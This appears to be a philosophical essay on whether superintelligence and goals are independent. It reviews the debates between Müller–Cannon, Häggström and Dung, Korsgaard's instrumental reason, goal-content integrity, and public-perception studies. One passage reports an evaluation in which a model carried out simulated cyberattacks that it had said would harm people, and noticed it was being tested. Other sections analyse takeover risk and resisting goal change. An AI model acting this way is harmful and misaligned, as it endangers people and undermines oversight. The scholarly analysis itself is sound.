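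This is better evidence than a thought experiment, but Dung acknowledges its limits. A system can't learn from a reward that comes too rarely, so not every reward function works. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence's broad real-world competence could come from as many kinds of reward as skill at a video game can. If only some rewards can produce that competence, high intelligence would indirectly limit a system's goals. The argument may also not apply to systems trained in other ways, such as by imitating examples, where it is harder to say what the final goal is, or whether there is one.

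Dung also has to assume that the reward function determines the system's goal, where "goal" means only a pattern in behaviour. A robot rewarded for reaching exits might learn to look for green signs instead, if every exit in its training had one. The engineers would then have failed to choose its goal, but this wouldn't count against the orthogonality thesis, since the robot's skill didn't determine its goal either.

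Anthropic's model Mythos 5 provides a more troubling example. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a report published by the UK AI Security Institute in October 2026 (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), found that the model often said, when asked directly, that a cyberattack would harm a real person, yet carried out the attack in simulated replays of the same situation. The model also often insisted, on poor grounds, that its target was simulated, so it may have been reasoning badly about the facts rather than recognising a wrong and not caring. In a wider set of simulated tests, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 did so in none, but it was also more likely to suspect that it was in an alignment test.

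## Whether the risk argument uses two meanings of intelligence

A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would be no great danger if people could switch it off. The argument that superintelligence threatens humanity therefore needs both the orthogonality thesis and the assumption that a superintelligence would be too powerful to control. Müller and Cannon think that both claims are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. They conclude that the two claims cannot be combined in one argument.

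Their article appeared online in the philosophy journal *Ratio* in July 2021. They set out what they take to be the standard argument:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

An existential risk here is a danger that humanity will die out. Müller and Cannon call the first premise the singularity claim and illustrate it with the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 remark that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines. These would then leave human intelligence far behind, and people would have to hope that the ultraintelligent machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis without Bostrom's qualifier "more or less".

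### The two senses

Müller and Cannon think the first premise is about general intelligence. Their main evidence is Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". They take this to mean a greater degree of the intelligence humans have. People can ask whether their goals are worth having and sometimes change them on moral grounds, so on this reading one would expect a superintelligence to be able to as well.

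The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. Müller and Cannon mark the two senses with the letters $g$ and $i$:

1. Superintelligent$_g$ AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence$_i$ can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent$_{g,i}$ AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

This argument is invalid because its premises could be true and its conclusion false. "Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark" fails for the same reason.

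Müller and Cannon are right that the extra abilities that make an agent generally intelligent might rule out some goals. Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, a goal that is possible for an instrumentally intelligent agent may not be possible for a generally intelligent one. In the same way, some healthy adult dogs weigh two kilos, but no healthy adult Great Dane does.

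The 2014 definition may not require those extra abilities. Bostrom defines superintelligence by how well a machine performs and explicitly takes no position on how it works inside or whether it has conscious experiences. A machine could outperform every human at ethics by writing better papers and giving better advice. Müller and Cannon's argument also requires the machine to apply this skill to its own goals and then change them.

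Wilks (2019) quotes a looser definition of Bostrom's, which requires a superintelligence to beat the best human minds only in "many very general cognitive domains", and says Bostrom concedes that it is vague. The definition has to cover many domains because computers have long beaten people at narrow tasks such as arithmetic and chess. But because it requires only "many" domains rather than "virtually all", a machine could meet it and still be very bad at ethics.

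The argument is valid only if it uses "intelligence" in the same sense throughout. Müller and Cannon find a problem with using either sense.

| Sense used in both premises | Superintelligence would escape control | Any level of intelligence can go with any goals |
|---|---|---|
| General | Plausible | Doubtful, because the agent could reflect on its goals |
| Instrumental | Doubtful, because the agent's outlook is too narrow | Plausible |

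If both premises are about general intelligence, a defender has to explain why a superintelligence would keep a terrible goal. Müller and Cannon list four possible explanations. Intelligent agents might be unable to reflect on their goals, might be able to but never do it, might reflect but never revise a goal, or might revise a goal but fail to act on the new one. Müller and Cannon say all four conflict with the fact that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

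Humans sometimes reflect on their goals and change them, but this rules out only the claim that no intelligent agent ever does so. Humans also sometimes reflect for years and keep a monstrous goal. Examples of human behavior can't refute the orthogonality thesis, because it is a claim about which agents are possible.

### The soldier and the general

Alternatively, both premises could be about instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon grant that an instrumental superintelligence is possible but doubt that it would threaten humanity. AlphaGo already plays Go at a superhuman level, and nobody expects it to take over the world. A chess program optimises its play without any other information about the world, including what the pieces look like.

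Müller and Cannon contrast such programs with an imaginary one, described by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, whose goal is to play chess as well as possible. After much self-improvement, it works out that it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity. It might study its opponents' psychology, or conclude that killing all humans was the safest way to win. Müller and Cannon point out that this machine is dangerous because it can consider things beyond the chessboard. They call this stepping out of a "frame", meaning the range of things an agent treats as relevant. An adult also does this when they let a small child win at chess because they remember that the point is for both of them to have fun.

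Müller and Cannon's main illustration is an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out orders. The soldier has to think about survival, among other things, but the problem stays the same. A general has to keep working out what the problem is, because events on the battlefield change what matters. The general may even decide to lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon think that describing both as "just problem solving" misses this difference. In their view, a machine that could defeat humanity would have to think like the general, and they see no reason why an agent with such a broad view would be unable to reflect on its goals.

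The difference is real, but the example doesn't support the conclusion. In Müller and Cannon's story, the general gives up a battle because it was only a means to winning the war, and never asks whether the war is worth winning. The general is therefore much more flexible than the soldier about means, but no more reflective about the final goal. People fear exactly this kind of machine, one with the general's breadth of view and the goal of winning a war against humanity.

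Commanders do sometimes question their wars. The Indian emperor Ashoka renounced conquest out of remorse, but only after his invasion of Kalinga had killed a great many people. Even if every general intelligence eventually gave up a terrible goal, it could do enormous harm first. Müller and Cannon's argument would need reflection to change the goal before that harm occurred.

### What a Go program could think

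Müller and Cannon make the same point with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary program with instrumental superintelligence and the goal of winning at Go. They list thoughts that the standard argument seems to allow the program: that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it can't win if somebody turns it off, that dominating the world would improve its chances, and that it should kill all humans for the same reason.

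The other list has ten thoughts that the program supposedly can't have, including that winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that the program is responsible for its actions, that killing all humans has negative utility if all else is equal, that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, and that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find the line between the lists arbitrary. They ask why a program that can realise it needs electricity would never realise that it ought to think about its goals.

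Some of the forbidden thoughts would clearly be useful to the Go program. One is that stabbing a human hurts them and so is something to avoid, since a program that plans to bribe and threaten people has to know what hurts them. Another is that world domination may cause suffering and violate people's rights, which is useful to know because people fight back. The program might even learn that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, if inconsistency made it lose games. A defender of the orthogonality thesis should accept that the program can know all of this. The program may still lack the view that the suffering counts against its plan for a reason unrelated to Go.

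In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström answers by distinguishing between considering a thought (weak accessibility) and concluding that it is true (strong accessibility). All ten thoughts are weakly accessible to a superintelligence, but whether each is strongly accessible depends on whether it is true.

Häggström argues that some of these claims are false for the program. For an agent whose only goal is to win at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing all humans makes no difference to the number of wins, its utility is zero. The program is intelligent enough to recognize this, so it rejects the claim that killing everyone has negative utility. Häggström reads "better" in the claim about promises the same way.

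Under any theory of ethics, an agent can consider a claim without accepting it, and this is enough to show that the orthogonality thesis doesn't rule out thoughts. But when Häggström calls the thoughts false, he assumes that evaluative words refer to the agent's own goals, which a moral realist denies. If killing everyone is bad whatever a superintelligence wants, the superintelligence might well conclude that it is bad, and Häggström would have to explain why it would kill everyone anyway. He answers that it might not care, but concedes that this explanation would fail if the Moral Realism Tall Order held.

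### Whether all intelligence serves a goal

Häggström also rejects the division into two kinds of intelligence. He says he would find it hard to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, and proposes treating all intelligence as instrumental until someone produces a clear counterexample. Both premises would then use "intelligence" in the same sense, and the argument would be valid.

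In Häggström's most striking example, a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a paperclip maximiser and can read its source code. The captor orders the maximiser to adopt the same goal. It threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it comes across if the maximiser refuses, and promises to make and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips, the size of Sweden's highest mountain, Kebnekaise, if it obeys. The maximiser works out that obeying leads to more paperclips and rewrites its goal. So an agent can reflect on its final goal, and even replace it, by purely instrumental reasoning. Häggström adds in a footnote that the threat works on an agent that follows either of the two classical decision theories, but apparently not on one that follows functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial theory designed partly to make agents immune to blackmail.

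Müller and Cannon could fairly reply that this isn't the kind of reflection they had in mind. The maximiser concludes that it should stop wanting paperclips because that would lead to more of them, without ever considering whether paperclips are worth having.

Calling all intelligence instrumental also creates a problem. A woman who wonders whether her career is worth the time it takes from her family is using her intelligence, and Häggström can say that this serves her goal of living well. But if "instrumental" is broad enough to cover her thinking, it also covers the moral reflection Müller and Cannon discuss. They can then accept Häggström's terminology and ask whether an agent that reflects in this way could have any goal at all. His terminology makes the argument valid, but it moves the dispute to whether the second premise is true.

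Häggström addresses that premise by considering the four explanations. He rejects the first, that a superintelligence would be unable to reflect on its goals, because it contradicts the definition of superintelligence. He rejects the last, that it might revise a goal and not act on the new one, because researchers use an AI's "goal" to mean whatever it acts to achieve. He thinks a superintelligence would sometimes reflect on its final goals, though nobody knows how often. People seem to do this more than other animals, which might suggest that a superintelligence would do it even more, but Häggström calls this "extrapolating wildly" and says the frequency may depend on how engineers design the machine.

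The remaining explanation is that the machine would reflect and keep its goal. Häggström defends this by appealing to goal-content integrity, except in special cases such as the captured maximiser. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a paperclip maximiser with supreme intelligence couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some more fundamental measure.

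This answer would work equally well whatever superintelligences turned out to be like. Suppose that all of them gave up the goal of making paperclips as soon as they thought about ethics. Häggström could still say that none of them had really been a paperclip maximiser, but the orthogonality thesis would be false, because no superintelligence would have paperclips as its final goal. Häggström admits this circularity. At this point his reply can succeed even if moral realism is true, as long as realism doesn't guarantee that intelligent agents will discover the moral truth and obey it.

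Häggström suggests that people's readiness to change their goals, which Müller and Cannon treat as a sign of general intelligence, may instead be a symptom of confusion. People don't know clearly what they want, so they try one aim after another until something suits them, and others can easily influence them. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser would know what it wanted. The closest human comparison to it that Häggström offers is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose.

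The addict is an odd example, because many addicts wish they didn't want the drug, and some give it up. Someone who wished to be rid of a craving would be a better example for Müller and Cannon. But Häggström is right that changing one's mind often isn't a mark of intelligence. Whether a particular change shows intelligence depends on whether the new goal is better, and realists and their opponents disagree about what "better" means.

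### Two ways to repair the argument

Müller and Cannon look for an extra assumption that would save the argument. One candidate is relativism, the view that any goal is as good as any other. If relativism were true, people reflecting on which goals are worth having would have nothing to discover. A machine, however intelligent, could then never learn by reflection that paperclips were a poor choice, so the orthogonality thesis would hold for general intelligence too.

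Müller and Cannon think this assumption would put people who warn about AI in an awkward position. They would have to say that human extinction is a risk according to their own ethics, that it might be welcome according to somebody else's, and that there is no way to discuss which ethics is better. Müller and Cannon complain that nobody who gives the standard argument states or defends the assumption.

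Häggström calls this "a pretty bad straw man". He is very sceptical about moral realism but says he argues about ethics almost every day. He cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, an expressivist, who holds that moral judgments express attitudes instead of reporting facts. Blackburn is as certain as any realist that stomping on babies is wrong, and suspects that realists who insist this is "true" are often only adding emphasis.

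Häggström has the stronger argument here. A person who doesn't want to be eaten can call a tiger a risk without a theory of ethics. Likewise, relativists can warn about AI because they and nearly everyone else would rather live. But the repair requires something many philosophers reject, so a defender of the standard argument would do better not to depend on the repair.

Müller and Cannon also consider whether a superintelligence might conclude that human extinction was the best outcome. They think there are some arguments for this conclusion, though they don't advocate it, and they add that acting on it might not involve harming anyone. They say that people who warn about AI don't hold the view that extinction would be ethically best but sad for humans. Häggström replies that Bostrom comes close to this view in *Superintelligence*, where he suggests a compromise in case the true morality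 is to maximise pleasure. Almost the whole accessible universe, a hundred billion galaxies, would become matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible, while humans and other animals would keep the Milky Way.

The other way to repair the argument is to assume that a superintelligence could have moral insight without moral motivation. It would see that its goals weren't the ones it should pursue, but pursue them anyway. Müller and Cannon allow that this is possible but ask whether anyone can have the insight without the motivation, whether a superintelligence could lack motivation altogether, and whether a machine with no motivation would be a threat. They add that the argument would then no longer need the orthogonality thesis.

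Only the first of these questions is a problem for Bostrom. A machine that doesn't care about morality may still care about paperclips, so we needn't imagine it has no motivation at all. This repair would also support the orthogonality thesis rather than make it unnecessary. A machine that understands ethics perfectly and still wants only paperclips combines general intelligence with a terrible goal, which is the combination Müller and Cannon found doubtful.

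### An ability and a goal

Dung in effect defends this second repair in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*. Müller and Cannon read the orthogonality thesis as denying any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. Dung answers that the thesis is about how intelligence relates to final goals, and moral reasoning is an ability rather than a final goal. Under the thesis, every superintelligence might be the world's best moral reasoner and still might not care about the answers. Similarly, a defence lawyer can work out exactly what would convict a client without wanting a conviction.

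Dung's reply to Müller and Cannon seems to me the most direct, because it applies to general intelligence as they understand it. Dung can grant that the machine has every ability on their list, including the ability to reconsider its goal, and point out that having an ability doesn't give anyone a motive to use it.

Dung's reply is compatible with moral realism, since it allows that a machine could give correct answers about what it ought to do, which requires that such answers exist. But the reply assumes that a superintelligence can be motivated only by what contributes to goals it already has. Realists who think moral knowledge can motivate by itself will reject this assumption, and Dung answers them separately with the argument about sincere judgment.

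The difficulty is that people seem to change their final goals after thinking about them. One of the two replies Dung suggests is that humans' real final goals may be basic biological drives, such as the drives for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up after reflection. This fits the case of hunger strikers, who refuse to eat for a cause but still get hungry, so they have overridden the drive without losing it. However, it is hard to believe that everything else people care about is only a means to satisfying such drives. For example, someone who loses their religious faith and stops wanting to serve God has apparently lost a final goal.

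Dung's other reply is that humans and machines may differ. Engineers often set an AI system's goal by a process that doesn't depend on how well the system reasons, such as choosing what to reward. Human goals may not arise this way, so intelligence and final goals might be independent in machines but not in people. This is the better reply, because Müller and Cannon's evidence about reflection comes entirely from humans.

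*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This argument is plausible, and it shows that evolved intelligence comes with some values. But it applies to spiders as much as to people, so it gives no reason to expect those values to be kind. It also has little bearing on a machine whose builders, rather than natural selection, decide what it needs to learn.

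### What people expect from a clever machine

People may find it natural to think that a superintelligence would reconsider a wicked goal. Müller and Cannon say that this thought depends on general intelligence, and that an agent with only instrumental intelligence wouldn't reflect on its goals. Some recent experiments suggest that many people expect better motives even when told to think only about skill at reaching goals.

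In *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, the psychologists Simon Myers and Jim Everett report nine studies with about 3,900 participants in total. They say they registered their plans for all nine before collecting data, though their supplement is inconsistent about Study 1a. In the first six studies, they described intelligence broadly, as abilities such as reasoning, gaining knowledge and solving problems, and participants generally expected more intelligent agents to be more moral.

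Studies 2a, 2b and 3 bear most directly on Bostrom's definition. Myers and Everett told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent was working towards. They also separated moral competence (knowing people's moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and being able to justify actions) from moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair). This is close to Dung's distinction between an ability and a goal, and someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis could expect greater intelligence to bring more moral competence without contradiction.

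In Study 2a, 353 people read about either a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI. The description said experts had found the agent's intelligence to be very high or very low. In Study 2b, 362 people read about Tom or OmegaAI with low intelligence, rated the agent, learned that a breakthrough had made it far more intelligent, and rated it again. Both studies used a 1-to-7 scale. In Study 3, 365 people read about a similar breakthrough and directly rated how much it would change the agent, from −50 (drastically reduced) to 50 (drastically increased).

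| Study and agent | Moral motivation | Effect size for motivation | Effect size for competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a, AI | 2.77 (low intelligence), 4.03 (high) | 0.89 | 1.55 |
| 2a, human | 3.79 (low intelligence), 4.65 (high) | 0.88 | 2.50 |
| 2b, AI | 2.76 before, 4.51 after | 1.07 | 1.52 |
| 2b, human | 3.94 before, 4.78 after | 0.56 | 1.54 |
| 3, AI | Expected change of +14.2 | 0.92 | 1.25 |
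| 3, human | Expected change of +11.8 | 0.89 | 1.23 |

The effect sizes are Cohen's $d$, the difference between averages divided by how much individual answers vary. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large. Study 2a compared different people, while the other two studies measured changes, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. But participants consistently expected a big increase in moral competence and a smaller but still substantial increase in moral motivation.

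Participants in Study 2a rated the highly intelligent OmegaAI about as morally motivated as an average person, and the unintelligent one well below that. Perhaps some of them thought that a machine too unintelligent to achieve anything hardly had motives at all, and that an intelligent one was more like a person. Part of the effect would then come from seeing the machine as having a mind, not from believing that intelligence improves character. This can't be the whole explanation, because the ratings for Tom rose too.

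The extra intelligence also made participants trust OmegaAI more. In Study 2b, its average trustworthiness rating rose from 2.48 to 4.52, while Tom's hardly changed. Participants in Study 2b also rated OmegaAI slightly less dangerous after the breakthrough, but those in Study 3 expected the breakthrough to make it more dangerous.

These studies examine how people infer character from intelligence, and they can't show whether the inferences are sound. Myers and Everett say that the orthogonality thesis could be true or false whatever the public thinks. The participants weren't necessarily rejecting it, either, because someone can expect cleverer machines to have better motives and still accept that a clever machine could have terrible ones.

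The studies have other limits. The participants were recruited online in Britain and answered questions about imaginary agents after reading short descriptions of them. Myers and Everett added the narrow definition of intelligence to descriptions they had used before, so some participants may have kept the ordinary meaning in mind. Others may have assumed that an AI's developers would give it decent goals, which it could then pursue more effectively. Myers and Everett doubt this explanation because the descriptions attributed the change to a breakthrough in intelligence alone, and participants drew the same inference about Tom.

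Someone who judges by today's AI systems may also have a reasonable basis for the expectation. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable models tend to agree better with human moral judgments. They attribute this largely to developers' safety training, and point out that a capable model without such training doesn't show the same agreement. People who expect the agreement because a model is intelligent could therefore be roughly right about current models but badly wrong about one that hasn't had safety training.

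## Whether reasoning about means can stand without reasoning about ends

The philosopher David Chalmers contrasts two views of what a superintelligence would value in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). On a broadly Humean view, a system can have any values at any level of intelligence, so people should worry about which values it starts with. On a broadly Kantian view, some values are more rational than others, and a sufficiently rational system would have moral ones. Someone who holds the Kantian view and also thinks that rationality grows with intelligence can be more optimistic about superintelligence.

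Bostrom cites Chalmers's article only in a footnote on instrumental goals and doesn't discuss this contrast. He doesn't seem to need to, because he can grant that a paperclip maximiser fails Kant's test and say that he is writing about skill in choosing means. But some Kantians think that the principle of taking the means to one's ends depends on other principles about which ends to have. If they are right, the skill that Bostrom calls intelligence may not be separable from reasoning about ends.

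### Korsgaard's argument

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard makes the Kantian case in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) against the view that reason requires only that people take the means to their ends, whatever those ends are. She thinks this view can't explain why people are required to take those means.

A demand has to be something a person can fail to meet. Korsgaard describes a man who needs a course of injections to live past fifty but refuses it because he has a horror of needles. He seems to be failing to take the means to a long life. But suppose his end is whatever he most wants, and his behaviour reveals what that is. Then he wanted to avoid the needles more than he wanted to live, and he has done what reason requires. Nobody could break a rule like this, so it wouldn't be a rule. We can say the man is making a mistake only if living longer is still his end while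 he refuses the injections. Korsgaard thinks this requires the end to have some claim on him, beyond any fact about what he wants.

She concludes that people are bound to take the means to an end only if they have a reason to hold the end. If someone has no reason to go to Leeds, it's hard to see how they could be obliged to catch the only train there.

Many philosophers disagree with her about this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, and who knows that pressing a button is the only way to do it. Desire-based theories imply that he ought to intend to press it, while a value-based theory presumably implies that he ought not to, even though intending to press it would give his attitudes a kind of coherence.

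Bostrom doesn't have to choose between these theories, because he wants to predict what an agent will do. If Korsgaard is right, the madman has no obligation to press the button, but he may press it anyway. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser might have no reason to want paperclips, and so no obligation to buy wire, but still buy all the wire in the world. To predict this, an observer needs to know only that the machine reliably picks the plan that leads to the most paperclips.

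Bostrom writes of an agent's "instrumental reasons", and Korsgaard could object that an agent with worthless ends has none. But he can make the same point without the word "reasons". His instrumental convergence thesis is a claim about probability, since it concerns things that "increase the chances" of an agent's goal being realised. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and considers raising the probability that the goal is achieved as one candidate. Bostrom may well need to give that account, but he could do so without saying which goals are worth promoting.

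Korsgaard's point about mistakes is harder for Bostrom to avoid. If intelligence is a skill, it must be possible to exercise it badly. But every machine would count as perfectly intelligent if we inferred its goal from whatever it did, and so would a stone, since its goal would be to lie still. So Bostrom needs a way to identify the goal that doesn't assume the machine succeeds every time. He could look at how its designers wrote its utility function, or at what it tends to bring about across many situations. The factory agent that chose the wrong plan because it had a poor model made a mistake, since its goal was to make paperclips and it made fewer than it could have. We can say this without thinking it had any reason to pursue that goal, just as we can say that a dog digging for its bone in the wrong flower bed is making a mistake without thinking the dog is under an obligation.

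Korsgaard's argument therefore does not undermine Bostrom's predictions, at least when he is predicting a single choice. But he also predicts that a machine will usually keep the same final goal, and this does not follow from the fact that it chooses good means to its current goal.

### Why an agent would keep its goal

Bostrom bases this prediction on goal-content integrity, an agent's instrumental reason to stop anyone, including itself, from altering its final goals. Miller and colleagues explain the logic with a machine that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. Its only criterion for deciding which goal is better is the number of paperclips, and by that criterion switching is usually a terrible idea. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* argues more strongly that an agent that cares only about maximising its utility function will never choose an action it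 can predict would alter that function.

Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping one's goals is in a sense even more fundamental than survival, because a program can copy itself, move to another computer or swap memories with other programs. If someone deleted a paperclip maximiser while an exact duplicate carried on, there might be just as many paperclips, but there would be far fewer if the original survived and its goal changed to making thumbtacks. *AGI Safety Literature Review* lists goal-preservation and self-preservation as a single item, since both help to ensure that the agent's future versions pursue the same goals.

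Bostrom allows that an agent might sometimes change its final goals deliberately. It might do so to win trust, to save storage space, or to please or frustrate other agents that care what its goals are. It might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion.

Bostrom's footnotes add two stranger cases. In the first, an agent comes to describe the world in new terms and has to translate its goal into them. A machine with a goal about "solid objects" might have to do this after learning that solid objects are mostly empty space. In the second, an agent follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. If the agent believed that similar agents existed elsewhere in the universe, it might adopt an altruistic goal towards them, because doing so would be evidence that they had done the same for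 it. Bostrom notes that it could get the same result by acting as if it had the goal.

People seem much more willing to let their final goals change. Someone who decides to have a child may not like children, but may expect to love this one for its own sake once it is born. Bostrom suggests that such a person might already want to become someone who cares about another individual in this way, or might want the experience of being a parent and accept the change of goals as part of it.

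No agent in these cases discovers that its goal was bad and drops it for that reason. The agent that wants to become compassionate comes closest, but it already values compassion. Goal-content integrity is therefore very useful to defenders of the orthogonality thesis. Häggström and Dung can agree with Müller and Cannon that a general intelligence would reflect on its goals, and still defend the thesis, because the agent would judge any proposed new goal by its old one. Häggström admits in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that this defence is partly circular, since the right kind of moral realism would undermine it. A more recent objection doesn't depend on moral realism.

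### A paperclip maker on Monday and Tuesday

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Ends-rationality is a form of thick rationality, and Bostrom doesn't assume that a superintelligence would have it. Any requirement that his agents keep their goals would therefore have to come from means-rationality, and Southan, Ward and Semler argue that it can't.

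Suppose a machine can make ten paperclips on Monday and ten on Tuesday. On Monday it wants paperclips and makes all ten. That night it chooses to drop that goal and start wanting thumbtacks. On Tuesday, when it no longer wants paperclips, it makes ten thumbtacks and no paperclips. According to Southan and colleagues, the machine never fails to take a required means to a goal that it has. Making thumbtacks on Tuesday would have been irrational if it had still wanted paperclips.

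*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* makes a claim about what rationality permits. In a discussion of the article on the forum LessWrong, Southan says that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and that the argument doesn't predict that machines will abandon their goals. It implies only that a machine that did so would not be making an instrumental mistake.

A debate among philosophers about what means-rationality requires makes the idea easier to understand. Let $E$ mean that someone intends an end, $M$ that they intend the necessary means, and $R$ that rationality requires whatever follows it in brackets. There are two ways to state the requirement:

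$$\text{Narrow scope:}\quad E \rightarrow R(M) \qquad\qquad \text{Wide scope:}\quad R(E \rightarrow M)$$

A student intends to pass an exam and can do so only by studying tonight. On the narrow reading, rationality requires the student to study. On the wide reading, which Way supports in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, the student must either intend to study or stop intending to pass, so giving up on the exam would fully meet the requirement. Critics object that the wide reading treats these two options alike, although abandoning the exam because one can't face opening a book seems like a worse way to become coherent than deciding to study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* calls this the "symmetry" objection.

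On the wide reading, a machine that no longer wants paperclips violates nothing by making thumbtacks. But this applies only after it has dropped the goal. On Monday night the machine still wants paperclips, and it can foresee that dropping the goal will result in ten fewer paperclips.

### The delay objection

Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. In reply, they accept that an agent normally violates means-rationality if it ensures that it will later lack the means to its end. If the machine sold all its wire on Monday night and still wanted paperclips on Tuesday, it would have made an obvious mistake. But they think a goal is a special sort of means. Means-rationality, they write, "does not prohibit setting oneself up to fail" with respect to a goal that one will no longer have when the failure occurs. Once the machine has lost the goal, the ten paperclips are still missing,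 but the machine has not failed to achieve any goal it still has.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion answers with a simplified version of one of the article's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose this goal and leave the wall unfinished, but she doesn't press it. The critic says she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she wants the wall to be blue and rejects something necessary to make it blue. For the critic, it doesn't matter whether she has an unachieved goal on the second day. People are means-irrational when they fail to take the means necessary to their ends, which can happen long before they fail to achieve those ends.

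The critic seems to be right. Suppose a woman wants her savings to go to her nephew but never gets round to signing a will. The money goes to someone else after her death, when she no longer has any goals, so she never has a goal that she is failing to achieve. She has still failed to take the means to something she wanted. Southan and colleagues could say that their exception applies only when the means is the goal itself, and a will isn't a goal. But they made the exception because the failure comes too late to be a failure of the agent's goal, and that reason would excuse her as well.

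Their view is more convincing for some goals than for others. In another example from the article, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. One commenter counted this as one failure, judged by Monday's goal. Southan counted none, because Ronya may fail by "the goal" but never by "her goal", though Southan also conceded that cake wasn't the best case. Most people who look forward to cake want it only if they still feel like it when the time comes, so they lose nothing if the desire goes away. The woman's desire for her nephew to have the money isn't conditional in this way.

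### What the machine counts

Several commenters tried to express the disagreement in mathematics. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, and let $V_t(s_t)$ be how good that state is according to the goal the agent has at that time. $V_0$ is the goal it has now, when it is deciding. An agent could try to maximise either of these totals, where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over what might happen, weighted by probability:

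$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t V_0(s_t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\sum_t V_t(s_t)$$

The agent on the left judges the whole future by its present goal, while the one on the right judges each future moment by whatever goal it will have then. Commenters also described a myopic agent, which counts only the paperclips that exist now. The table shows how each of the three would score the paperclip maker's choice on Monday night, after it has made the first ten.

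| What the machine counts | Score if it keeps its goal | Score if it switches to thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips made on both days | 20 | 10 |
| What it wants on each day | 20 | 20 |
| Paperclips that exist on Monday | 10 | 10 |

Only the machine in the top row has a reason to refuse the switch. The machine in the middle row is indifferent between paperclips and thumbtacks, but it would much rather adopt a goal so easy that anything satisfies it.

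*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), by Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Marcus Hutter, proves that a "hedonistic" agent, which judges the future by its future goals, will give itself a utility function that assigns the highest possible value to everything. An "ignorant" agent, which doesn't consider how changing itself will affect what it does later, is indifferent and may or may not change its goal. An agent that foresees these effects and judges them by its current goal will resist changes to that goal.

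Southan denies that the timing problem assumes either a hedonistic or a myopic agent. Southan says the argument is about what it is to have a goal, and that dropping a goal needn't satisfy anything because it doesn't "dissatisfy anything" either. But the table still helps show where Southan and Bostrom disagree. All three machines can be equally good at prediction and planning. Each can predict exactly how many paperclips and thumbtacks there will be on Tuesday. They differ in what counts as success for them, which is a matter of their ends.

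Bostrom's argument for goal-content integrity therefore works for the agents he usually describes. His paperclip maximiser's goal is to have as many paperclips as possible in the whole of the future it can affect, which puts it in the top row. Giving up this goal would score badly by the machine's own standard, so a machine that always does what produces the most paperclips will keep it, even if rationality permits it to do otherwise. To this extent Southan and colleagues are wrong to reject goal preservation, or at least their argument gives no reason to expect such a machine to behave differently.

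A machine keeps its goal because the goal applies to the future as well as the present. A definition of intelligence that leaves out ends also leaves out this reason for keeping them. Defenders of Bostrom therefore can't infer from a machine's intelligence alone that it would protect its goal from reflection. They must also assume that it judges the future by what it wants now.

One commenter thought people were likely to build machines like that, because humans are roughly like that, current AI systems seem to be a bit like that, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't. Southan found this plausible and said that the article had a narrow target. Machines might keep their goals for many reasons other than instrumental rationality. But Bostrom's convergence thesis is meant to cover almost any superintelligence, however alien, and an argument based on humans and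 current systems covers fewer. This is less of a problem for the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that an intelligent machine with a stable bad goal be possible.

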